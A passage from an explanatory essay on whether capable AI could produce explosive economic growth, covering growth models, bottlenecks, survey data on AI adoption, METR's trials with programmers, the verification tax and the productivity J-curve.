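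Machine learning has improved a lot since 2017, so those scores are now mainly of historical interest. Later attempts have had mixed results. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, 2026) used data on the same families to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, only about 0.01 better than a model with one variable. But they used the same older kinds of model as the contestants, so the result is weak evidence about modern AI.

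A Dutch contest did include newer methods. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, report how 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using a survey and government records on the whole population. With the government records, the best model identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 45% of the people it picked out did not have one. A language model trained further on these life histories did slightly worse than a much older method based on decision trees. (The contest took place in 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since.)

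Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the difficulty is due to chance. They simulated couples whose plans were fully known, so the only uncertainty came from luck in conception, pregnancy and contraception. Even then, a model could identify at most 83–99% of the people in the survey who would have a child, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best real model identified 66%, so there was still a lot of room for improvement.

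Some newer models have made progress. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the lives of about 65,000 people in Germany. The model correctly predicted both a person's next major life event and their age at the time in 35% of cases, compared with 15% for the best older method. It predicted the event itself in 62% of cases, compared with 58%, so nearly all the improvement was in timing.

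### What a better optimiser could do

A capable optimiser would know about these problems and could try to allow for them by modelling people's responses, correcting its mistakes quickly, and choosing plans that work under many conditions.

Economists have modelled people's responses to policy for decades, and this is a good answer to much of the Lucas critique, but it doesn't solve the problem of trust. Once people expect 2% inflation, the government can lower unemployment by surprising them with 6%. If they know it will choose whatever looks best each year, they expect 6% from the start, and the country gets higher inflation without the extra jobs. The government does better if it binds itself to 2%, so in this case a skilled optimiser gains by giving up some of its freedom to act.

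Quick updating helps with forecasts that change behaviour. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a wide class of continually updating algorithms reaches a stable point. But to find a good stable point, an optimiser has to learn how people react to forecasts it has not yet made, which usually means trying some of them. The theory of Perdomo and colleagues also assumes that the same forecast always produces the same response, but drivers who discover that the traffic app is steering them may start to ignore it.

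For measures that people game, the best remedy is to check the facts directly. Satellite tracking can show when an ambulance arrived, and AI could compare every journey with the official record. Direct checks work much less well for something like school quality, which may take twenty years to show and which parents define differently. An optimiser could also choose at random from the top 14% of options instead of always taking the best one. If quality is normally distributed, a random choice from this group is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 1,000 options is on average about 3.2 above, so choosing at random gives up about half of the possible gain.

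The limits on predicting individual lives matter least when planning for a whole population. A ministry needs to know roughly how many babies will be born, not which families will have them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes theoretical work showing that, when help is very scarce, providing more of it usually does more good than improving how recipients are chosen. For example, a school that can afford tutors for every pupil does not need to predict which pupils will fall behind.

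AI is also getting better at predicting how groups respond. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested a specially trained language model on 15 social science experiments it had not seen. The model predicted the direction of the effect correctly about 90% of the time. Its estimates of the size were much better than those of general-purpose models but still wrong by 0.22 standard deviations on average, about the size of what psychologists call a small effect. That is useful for choosing which policies to try, but a government would still need to try them. Participants in such experiments also have little reason to outwit the researchers, whereas a company has a reason to look for a way around a new tax.

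Frequent correction compensates for much of the unpredictability that chaos causes, just as a pilot can land in gusts nobody could have forecast an hour earlier. It helps less with decisions that are hard to reverse, such as where to build a hospital that will stand for fifty years.

These methods help least against a rival who has them too. Each side can model the other, update just as fast and prepare for the same surprises, so the two are evenly matched again, as in the lawsuit. The most promising way out is to stop competing. If both sides' AI systems predict the same verdict, the litigants can settle the £1 million case and save the £500,000 they would have spent fighting it, as long as neither thinks it can gain more by bluffing.

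## The view that capable AI removes or goes around bottlenecks

Most of the limits described so far come from people. Nurses take years to train, officials must read files before signing them, and people improve only slowly at the few tasks left to them. Economists and AI researchers who take explosive growth seriously ask what would happen if firms could manufacture workers the way they manufacture machines. Their case depends more on what standard growth theory implies once labour is no longer scarce than on brilliant inventions.

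### What changes when firms can build workers

If a country doubled its machines and buildings but not its workforce, output would rise by about a quarter, because capital earns roughly a third of income (2^(1/3) is 1.26). Each further round of investment would add less, so investment alone cannot keep an economy growing.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider the opposite extreme, in which machines can do everything that people do:

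Y = A·K + B·L

Machines and people both add to total output, and machines can also build more machines. If one machine can build half a new machine in a year and 60% of output goes into new machines, their number grows by 30% a year before wear and tear, with no improvement in technology. The human workforce stays the same size and soon hardly affects total output. If engineers also raise the output of each machine, growth gets faster every year.

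Research adds another loop. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated how quickly ideas get harder to find, and their figures imply that doubling the resources for research eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth then keeps accelerating if:

β + 0.32 > 1

The 0.32 comes from Bloom's estimate (2^0.32 is 1.25). β measures how strongly output responds to increases in the inputs that investment can buy. Today that means capital, so β is about 0.35 and the sum is 0.67, below the 1 needed for growth to accelerate. If money can also buy workers, β comes close to 1. Doubling all these inputs would then eventually multiply output by about 2.5, which pays for more than another doubling, so the next doubling takes less time. Scarce land or energy would pull β below 1, but growth would still accelerate as long as β stayed above 0.68.

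Erdil and Besiroglu think something similar happened for much of history, when better farming fed more people, who in turn had more ideas. This feedback loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. They accept that other explanations of economic history, such as better institutions, deserve some weight. If those explanations are right, a larger workforce might have less effect.

### Cheap workers and a burst of automation

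An AI workforce could produce explosive growth even without new ideas, if it were cheap enough. A company has to train a system only once, and can then run as many copies of its best worker as it has chips for. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, the growth rate is the share of output that people invest, multiplied by what each dollar's worth of machines and AI workers produces in a year. America's capital stock produces about 40 cents per dollar. If cheap AI workers raised that to $1.50, investing a fifth of output would give growth of 30%. Growth exceeds 30% if:

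cost of one AI worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here s is the share of output invested. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at about $15,000, based on the price of AI chips and an estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The economy would then need to invest 20% of its output, which is normal for a Western country.

This result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. If the brain does 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which is also plausible, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would close that tenfold cost gap in roughly eight years. The formula also leaves out robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots at about $100,000 each, and adding one to every AI worker would raise the necessary investment from 20% of output to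 83%. They expect mass production to make robots much cheaper, but until then the calculation is far more convincing for office work than for nursing or construction.

Their third argument allows for some tasks always being done by people. It uses the same weak-link formula as Jones and Tonetti, but assumes that displaced workers and all other inputs move to the remaining tasks instead of sitting idle. The table shows how much this reallocation matters if AI makes 90% of tasks infinitely productive.

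| σ | Who moves to the remaining tasks | Output multiplies by | Longest burst that still gives 30% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Nobody | 2.7 | 4 years |
| 0.3 | Everybody | 27 | 13 years |
| 0.5 | Nobody | 10 | 9 years |
| 0.5 | Everybody | 100 | 18 years |

Retraining everybody within a few years is unrealistic, so the true figure for a quick burst is probably closer to the lower figure for each σ. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the least robust of their three arguments, partly because infinite productivity needs an enormous number of chips. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if the software were as efficient as a brain. That capacity had been doubling every ten months, and at that pace it would take about seven more years to match the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers.

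### Laws, land and the preference for people

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. On regulation, they point out that the computing power needed for a given result has been halving every 9 to 16 months. At the faster rate, a project needs about a thousandth of the original computing power after seven and a half years. A government that started by policing only the largest data centres would therefore have to police ever smaller ones.

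They expect AI rules to be more like nuclear arms control, which has not stopped countries from acquiring bombs, than like the regulation of nuclear power stations. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial lead by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway. This is good evidence that a country cannot keep a valuable technology to itself, but much weaker evidence that rules on using a technology at home will fail. Smuggling would not help a hospital get around rules on who may prescribe drugs, for example.

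Physical ceilings are a long way off. Buildings and cities cover about 1.5% of the world's habitable land, and Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight. They also calculate how much of a drag a fixed resource such as land would be once machines can do all the work. If land keeps a constant share of income, the economy eventually grows at:

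rate of technological progress / land's share of income

With progress of 1.2% a year and land's share of income at 5%, growth would be 24% a year, compared with 1.8% if labour is also fixed. If land's share were 20%, growth would be only 6%. Natural resources now earn less than 5% of income. But if nothing can replace them, their share will rise towards 100% as everything else becomes abundant, and growth will become very slow.

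The harder question is how fast anyone can build. China's economy grew about 10% a year for long periods and 15% at its peak, and explosive growth would need twice that peak rate. Erdil and Besiroglu don't rule this out, because they think it isn't too far outside experience and AI would help with the building. However, China was catching up with richer countries and could buy or copy factory designs that already worked elsewhere.

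Some people will always want a human therapist or a human chess champion. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if such work makes up 10% of the economy and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is about 0.7, output could still grow about 3,000-fold. If it makes up 25% and σ is 1/3, output could grow eightfold. They add that chip production and armies could expand explosively even if consumers' preference for human work held back GDP.

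Nine weak objections could together make a strong one. If each had a 10% chance of preventing explosive growth and the chances were independent, there would be a 61% chance that at least one would prevent it. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the chances are linked, because intelligence that can find a way around one bottleneck can probably find a way around others. That is reasonable, but it also means that several bottlenecks would probably remain at the same time if intelligence turned out to be less useful than expected. Overall, they estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all tasks.

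### GATE and its $25 trillion puzzle

*GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, turns these arguments into year-by-year simulations. Erdil started the project at the research organisation Epoch AI and Besiroglu coordinated it, so the model is a more detailed version of their case and not an independent check on it. In the model, investors buy chips, developers use them to train and run AI, AI takes over tasks, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. Epoch AI says the results depend on the model's assumptions, and trusts the general patterns more than the numbers.

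Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in their model can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated about 50–70%. They then made the model more cautious by assuming that AI developers captured only part of the value they created, that investors were unsure how much work AI could ever do, and that displaced workers never moved to other tasks. With these assumptions, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

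GATE uses a σ of about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, but most of the difference in projected growth comes from how quickly tasks are automated. At that σ, the formula behind the burst argument gives a gain of about 2.5 times from making 30% of tasks infinitely productive, if all workers move to the remaining tasks. That gain amounts to growth of 20% a year if it is spread over five years, but only 3% a year over thirty.

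The simulated economy automates so quickly because it invests so much. In GATE, the optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest real commitments at the time, was $500 billion. In the model, such a large upfront investment is worthwhile because the world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year, so replacing them sooner would be very valuable. Adding the limits on developers' profits and investors' confidence only reduced optimal investment from 24% of world output to 15%.

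Potlogea and Ho suggest that real investors may fear regulation or taxes, or may be too cautious. They also admit that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see, but still take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. A better reading is that much of the model's speed is unrealistic. Nobody could have spent $25 trillion on chips in 2025, because there were far too few factories to make them. Potlogea and Ho themselves thought the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 was extremely unlikely. Golub, who reviewed the model, calls its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial, but values it as a starting point for argument.

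Critics also object that GATE has many tasks but only one consumer good, so it leaves out part of the Baumol effect. Suppose people spend half their money on goods whose productivity rises by 40% a year and half on services where it rises by 4%. Overall productivity then grows by 22%. As goods get cheaper, spending shifts to services, and once goods make up only 10% of spending, growth is down to 7.6%. Farming shrank in this way from about half of the economy to a couple of per cent as food became cheap. Defenders of rapid growth reply that AI doesn't have to improve every product equally, as long as it improves the slowest ones fast enough. In the example, growth eventually settles at the 4% rate of services, so long-run growth depends on whether AI can make services improve faster. GATE can't be used to test this because it doesn't model services separately from goods.

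### Why an AI might be easier to take on than a person

Standard growth models barely cover offices, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the opposite view to Amodei. He called slow diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do the job. Companies hire people all the time, he argued, although a new employee takes months to become useful and may prove a bad choice. An AI could read a company's messages and files in minutes, share what it learned with every other copy, and arrive already vetted. If firms hire people despite these problems, they should take on equally capable AI even faster.

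The argument doesn't imply that change will come soon. Patel still hires people to pick clips from interview transcripts, because a model does the job moderately well but doesn't learn from feedback as an employee would. On this view, slow adoption is a sign that AI is not yet good enough, and much of the delay would disappear once it was.

Amodei replied that AI would spread faster than any earlier technology, but not infinitely fast. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from almost nothing at the start of 2023 to $9–10 billion in 2025. But big companies adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, months later than start-ups, even though any developer could easily install it. Their lawyers and security teams had to approve it, and managers had to explain the expense to the people below them.

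Amodei was also planning for delay. He thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" might be one to three years away, but that trillions of dollars in revenue could take another year or two, or conceivably five. Companies have to order computing power a year or two ahead, and he said Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought enough for $1 trillion of revenue and earned $800 billion. Because a company that sells AI has an incentive to exaggerate the pace of AI, his caution is stronger evidence than his forecast.

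The comparison with hiring works best when an AI does the same work that an employee did, under the same manager. But the comparison leaves out the laws, licences and insurance that societies already have for human workers. A hospital knows who is liable when a nurse gives the wrong dose. An AI's ability to read all of the hospital's files does not determine who would be liable for its mistakes.

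Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five things that limit even a very intelligent system. Physical processes take time, such as the growth of cells and animals. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where collecting more may require a larger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Human laws and habits prevent or slow many plans, and the laws of physics are absolute. Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back severely at first, but he thinks it will find ways around most of them over time, for example by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals.

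He predicted that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. In the interview with Patel, he distinguished discovering a cure from delivering it. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach people widely, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after researchers developed a vaccine.

### Competition between firms and between states

Slow organisations may not need to change if faster ones replace them. Suppose firms built around AI start with 5% of a market and grow by 50% a year, while established firms grow by 2%. The new firms will have half the market in less than eight years, even if no established firm reforms. Established firms can anticipate this, and Amodei told Patel that many were already taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing rules to get Claude Code.

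States face similar pressure. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that governments will struggle to act together to hold AI back if it brings military advantage as well as wealth. A country might accept slower growth to keep human judges and doctors, but it would find it harder to accept a rival with much better weapons.

The argument is therefore strongest for armed forces and for lightly regulated industries that sell across borders, such as software. It is weaker for hospitals, where new competitors need the same licence as existing ones and patients rarely travel abroad for treatment. Competition can also reduce the reward for innovation. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which faster research shortens the time an inventor can profit from each discovery, so firms invest less. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, firms that automate research beyond a certain point may switch from radical projects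 to small improvements, because a rival would soon overtake a big breakthrough. These results are theoretical, but they show that competition doesn't always speed up progress.

### How quickly machines take on new tasks

Explosive growth is possible even in an economy full of weak links, if the links do not stay weak for long. Trammell and Korinek set out a simple version of the model by Aghion and the two Joneses. As long as firms build enough machines to keep up, output multiplies each year by:

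(1/(1 − a))^(1/(1 − σ))

Here a is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over that year.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Growth at σ = 0.3 | Growth at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (the American average since 1950) | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 4.2% (the computer industry) | 6% | 9% |
| 10% | 16% | 23% |
| 17% | 30% | 45% |

Jones and Tonetti's low σ therefore does not rule out explosive growth. They forecast slow growth mainly because they start from the historical pace of automation. Ten times that pace would give 30% growth, which would last about ten years if people's share of tasks fell from 19% to 3%, and longer if machines could take over the remaining 3%.

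*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a faster route to explosive growth, in which discoveries in one industry help researchers in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation is fast enough. The simulation assumes that AI can do all software research, so it is not evidence that AI will.

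Coey points out that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task, whereas real firms would aim their research at the most expensive bottlenecks. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. And it assumes that research will go on working as it did in the past, although AI may help scientists combine earlier findings and choose better experiments. Coey suggests adding digital workers as a separate input that investment can expand, but admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

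Research can be aimed at bottlenecks, but past rates of automation already reflect a lot of such research. Employers have long wanted machines to do their most expensive work, yet they automated only 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year. The incentive would be much stronger if a few human tasks accounted for most of the economy's spending. Whether inventors could respond depends on how hard those tasks are to automate.

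Others who reject the slow forecast think AI has already broken the historical trend, because today's systems learn skills that carry over between tasks. They consider Jones and Tonetti's data too old to show much of this effect. The most optimistic critics argue that if general-purpose robots can soon do most physical work, σ for human tasks will hardly matter, because few essential tasks will still need a human.

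This makes robots a better test than further progress in software, which adds little to output on its own in Jones and Tonetti's model. A robot that learned to rewire old houses with a few weeks of practice and cost less than an electrician would be strong evidence that the historical pace of automation no longer applies.

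## How fast AI is being adopted and what it has changed so far

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations are slow to take up AI is easier to test than a forecast of automation, because surveys have tracked AI use in America since 2024. The surveys show widespread use but small time savings. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a series in the public database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows that 62% of Americans aged 18–64 used generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) in spring 2026, up from 45% in summer 2024. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, which is based on workers' own estimates, puts the time saved at only 2.2% of all working hours in early 2026, up from 1.6% a year earlier.

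### Many users, few hours

The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, who run the survey behind both figures, have compared AI's spread with that of earlier technologies. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* explains that they count from each technology's first mass-market product, such as the IBM PC of 1981 for the personal computer (PC). On this measure, AI has gained users much faster than the PC or the internet. Less than two years after ChatGPT's release, AI had reached the 40% of adults that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the PC 20% after three (Harvard Gazette, 2024). At work, however, AI had spread only about as fast as the PC.

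AI use looks smaller when measured by hours than by number of users, because a person who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, just like a programmer who runs AI agents all day. In late 2024, AI assisted only 1–5% of American working hours. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90% of users use AI every week, but only about a quarter use it daily. In late 2025, when 41% of workers used AI for their jobs, it saved 2% of all working hours, or roughly two hours a week for each user.

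The comparison with PCs counts only users. An IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981, so a firm that bought one probably gave it to someone who would use it for much of the day, whereas trying a chatbot costs nothing. AI may well be ahead of the early PC in users but behind it in hours of use.

Estimates for firms vary even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note that TechInformed summarises, compares three surveys. The Washington Times (2026) and American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* report two others.

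| What the survey counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American firms that have adopted AI (Census Bureau) | End of 2025 | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI on the job (Federal Reserve household survey) | October 2025 | 25% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work (Bick and colleagues' survey) | November 2025 | 41% |
| Businesses in four countries that report using AI (survey of executives) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
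| Workers whose employer has adopted AI (Atlanta Fed) | 2025 | 78% |

Firm size explains much of the spread between the surveys. If one firm with 200 employees uses AI and nine firms with five employees each do not, 10% of firms use AI, but 82% of workers work for a firm that does. Wording matters too, since the two surveys of workers were a month apart and still differ by 16 points. The trend within one survey is therefore more reliable than the level of adoption that any of them reports.

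Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms don't use AI very intensively, or at all. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, released their staff paper in November 2026, although they completed most of the analysis in June. Economists gave similar advice that month to Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, describing AI use as "wide but shallow" and saying that firms set the pace of adoption (Central Banking, *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh*, 2026).

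On balance, only 4% of firms in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab figures expect to start using AI over the next three years. Further gains will therefore have to come mainly from existing users applying AI to more of their work.

### The fastest and slowest uses

Change has been especially fast among AI companies and programmers. Carollo and colleagues find that companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Fortune (2026) reports that 60% of computing and web-hosting firms have adopted AI, the highest share of any sector. By February 2026, Claude Code was writing about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems.

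Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, told Fed chairman Warsh that AI had made the company's engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of new features by 80% (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). Both figures describe the same gain, because a feature that takes a fifth of the work costs 80% less.

At the same conference, Marc Andreessen, who co-leads a Fed task force on jobs and productivity, said that health care, education and housing "are not legally allowed to have rapid change". He expects regulation in these sectors to limit both job losses and growth. As a technology investor, he has an interest in lighter regulation.

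Regulation does not slow every use of AI in these sectors. Erik Wexler, who runs the hospital group Providence, said software for transcribing appointments saves some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. The software leaves diagnosis and prescribing to the doctor, so a hospital can approve it without first settling who is liable for an AI's medical decisions.

Regulation is not the only reason for slow adoption. In "other services", a category that includes car repair and hairdressing, AI saved only 1.3% of working hours in spring 2026, according to FRED. Much of that work is physical. The FRED figure for architects and engineers was 1.4% in summer 2025 and 3.9% a few months before spring 2026, so the numbers for single occupations are very noisy.

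### What trials with programmers have found

METR's best-known trial dates from early 2025, so its result describes the AI tools of that time. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the summary. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had known for five years on average, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

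METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the newcomers 4% faster, but both results are consistent with no change in speed. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most.

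In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers to estimate how AI had affected their speed and the value of their work. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Part of the difference comes from tasks that are quick with AI but were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a researcher could have read in a table. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had previously misjudged AI's effect, reported the smallest gains of any group.

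METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the latest measurement, compares two AI models. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning an AI model, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures how quickly the tools are improving, not their total benefit. It also covers only one task, whose result is easy to score. Still, the 2025 slowdown is not a good guide to today's models.

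Faster coding doesn't necessarily produce more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026, to compare firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. AI agents raised the amount of code by 20–30%, depending on the measure, but the number of completed tasks and projects did not rise significantly. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

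Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review, in which one engineer checks another's work before it goes live. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. The gap is about as large as one would expect from Amdahl's law. If coding is 40% of the work and becomes 30% faster, the whole job becomes about 10% faster.

### Frey's verification tax

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects the same bottleneck in every job where someone is accountable for the result. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) argues that earlier digital tools mostly avoided this problem. A spreadsheet could pass on a wrong figure, but it did not make arithmetic mistakes. AI can make plausible mistakes, so someone with expertise has to check its work. Frey calls the time this takes a "verification tax".

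Suppose a legal brief takes ten hours to write by hand and one hour with AI. If checking the AI's version takes four hours, the lawyer still works twice as fast. If checking takes ten hours, writing the brief by hand would have been faster. Frey gives the example of Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm that skipped the check and filed a court motion with citations that AI had invented, which the other side's lawyers found.

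The tax is lower where errors have minor consequences and are easy to spot. Frey cites a study in which AI made customer-support staff 14% more productive on average. He relies on METR's 2025 trial for the opposite case, but that trial is now weak evidence. Chen and Stratton's results on code review support his argument much better.

Frey's forecast that AI will fall short of the computer revolution is less convincing, because it assumes that checking AI's output will remain laborious. More reliable models need less checking, and AI can do some of it, for instance by testing code or looking up every citation in a brief. The need for human checking will last longest where the law requires a person to take responsibility. Frey also warns that firms that hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts will eventually run short of people who can check AI's work.

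### Data centres, prices and productivity

So far, AI has affected the American economy mostly by increasing demand, through a boom in share prices and the building of data centres. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts the capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's owner Alphabet at more than $400 billion in 2025, up from $97 billion in 2020. Their spending is projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than their operations bring in.

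Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the AI construction boom had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because America imports most of the equipment. Including the extra spending encouraged by rising share prices, the total was about 0.6%.

The construction boom has run into bottlenecks. Carollo and colleagues found that prices for software, and for memory chips and other goods that data centres need, rose enough to raise overall inflation. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* that many Fed officials also blame data centres for faster price rises. Van Nieuwerburgh considers electricity, transmission lines and suitable sites as important to AI's expansion as better chips and models.

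Gains from using AI are much harder to find. Carollo and colleagues think its effect on productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup in American productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. Frey notes that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but by only 0.2% over the year once the San Francisco Fed removed the effect of using workers and machines more intensively. In November 2026, Furman said he could see signs of an AI effect "if you squint". *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that executives perceive larger gains than their firms' figures show.

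Survey data on hours also suggest a small effect. The share of working time that AI saves rose by about half a percentage point between early 2025 and early 2026. If workers had turned all of the additional time saved into extra output, it would have added about half a percentage point to productivity growth, which often varies by more than that for unrelated reasons.

Some of AI's benefits do not show up in GDP. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied Americans' internet use at home from 2021 to 2024. People who took up AI spent more time browsing for leisure and no less time on productive tasks. Extra leisure makes people better off without raising GDP, as does the time a doctor gains when she finishes her notes early and goes home.

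### The productivity J-curve

Official figures may also miss gains that are still to come. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a productivity J-curve, in which a new general-purpose technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it steeply. Staff spend time redesigning procedures, cleaning up data and training one another. The firm pays for this work as it would for a new machine, but statisticians mostly do not count the result as an investment.

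Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and five of them spend two years reorganising the work around AI.

| Stage | Units sold | Uncounted investment | Measured output per worker | True output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| While reorganising | 95 | 5 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Afterwards | 110 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Measured productivity first falls by 5%, although nobody has become less productive. It then rises by 16%, but the true improvement is 10%. Electrification probably distorted the figures in the same way while factory owners rearranged their machines.

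This arithmetic also limits how much growth the J-curve can hide. Uncounted investment reduces measured growth only while it is rising as a share of the economy. To hide one percentage point of growth each year, it would have to rise by 1% of GDP every year, or about $300 billion in America. Hiding five points a year for three years would require uncounted investment of about 15% of GDP. The J-curve could therefore easily hide a gain of a few tenths of a point, but not explosive growth. Data centres have little effect on this limit, because statisticians already count most of the spending on them.

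Weak productivity figures are not evidence for the J-curve, since a disappointing technology would produce them too. Economists still disagree about whether AI will follow the J-curve or disappoint. In *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, Wells (2026) quotes Brynjolfsson on the potential for "massive productivity gains" and Daron Acemoglu, who finds it hard to see how today's kinds of AI could have very large effects on the whole economy. If the J-curve is right, productivity should rise first in firms that have finished reorganising. In *The AI Moment?* (2026), San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly recommends looking for such early signs in the data and inside businesses.

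### Effects on jobs

Weak hiring does not by itself show that AI is replacing workers, because fewer new workers may be looking for jobs. Job creation and labour force growth were both close to zero in 2025, according to *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026). Technology companies also had other reasons to hire less, since interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023 and many had overhired during the pandemic.

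Evidence on AI's effect on programmers' jobs is mixed. Research listed by the San Francisco Fed found that growth in coders' employment had slowed sharply, but Chen and Stratton detected no effect on employment at firms that adopted AI agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but the number of engineers could still have fallen by up to 13.8%. Because their method compares adopters with non-adopters, it would also miss a change that affects both equally, such as all software companies hiring fewer graduates because they expect better AI next year.

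Carollo and colleagues see some effect of AI on people early in their careers and in a few occupations, but expect most of the change to come later. A moderate effect on hiring is plausible, especially for beginners, but it is still hard to separate from the effects of other causes.

### Which predictions the data can test

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that many people would soon have access to AI but that their work would change slowly, and the surveys fit that prediction well. Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model implies that large gains on one task will lead to smaller gains in a firm's total output, as happened in Chen and Stratton's data. The firms in that data had adopted agents, so slow adoption alone cannot explain why output hardly rose. But the two explanations are still hard to separate, because code review could be an unavoidable weak link or a leftover from the old way of working,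 like the belts in an electrified factory.

Firms that started with AI would be a better test of what limits output. If they produce several times as much per engineer as established firms with the same tools, the established firms' organisation was holding them back. If reviews slow the new firms just as much, reviews are a real bottleneck. Brown reports that start-ups are more willing to let AI build products and fix bugs on its own, and that the number of new businesses launching each week on the payments platform Stripe has doubled in a year. This hints that reorganisation matters, but the number of launches is weak evidence of output per person.

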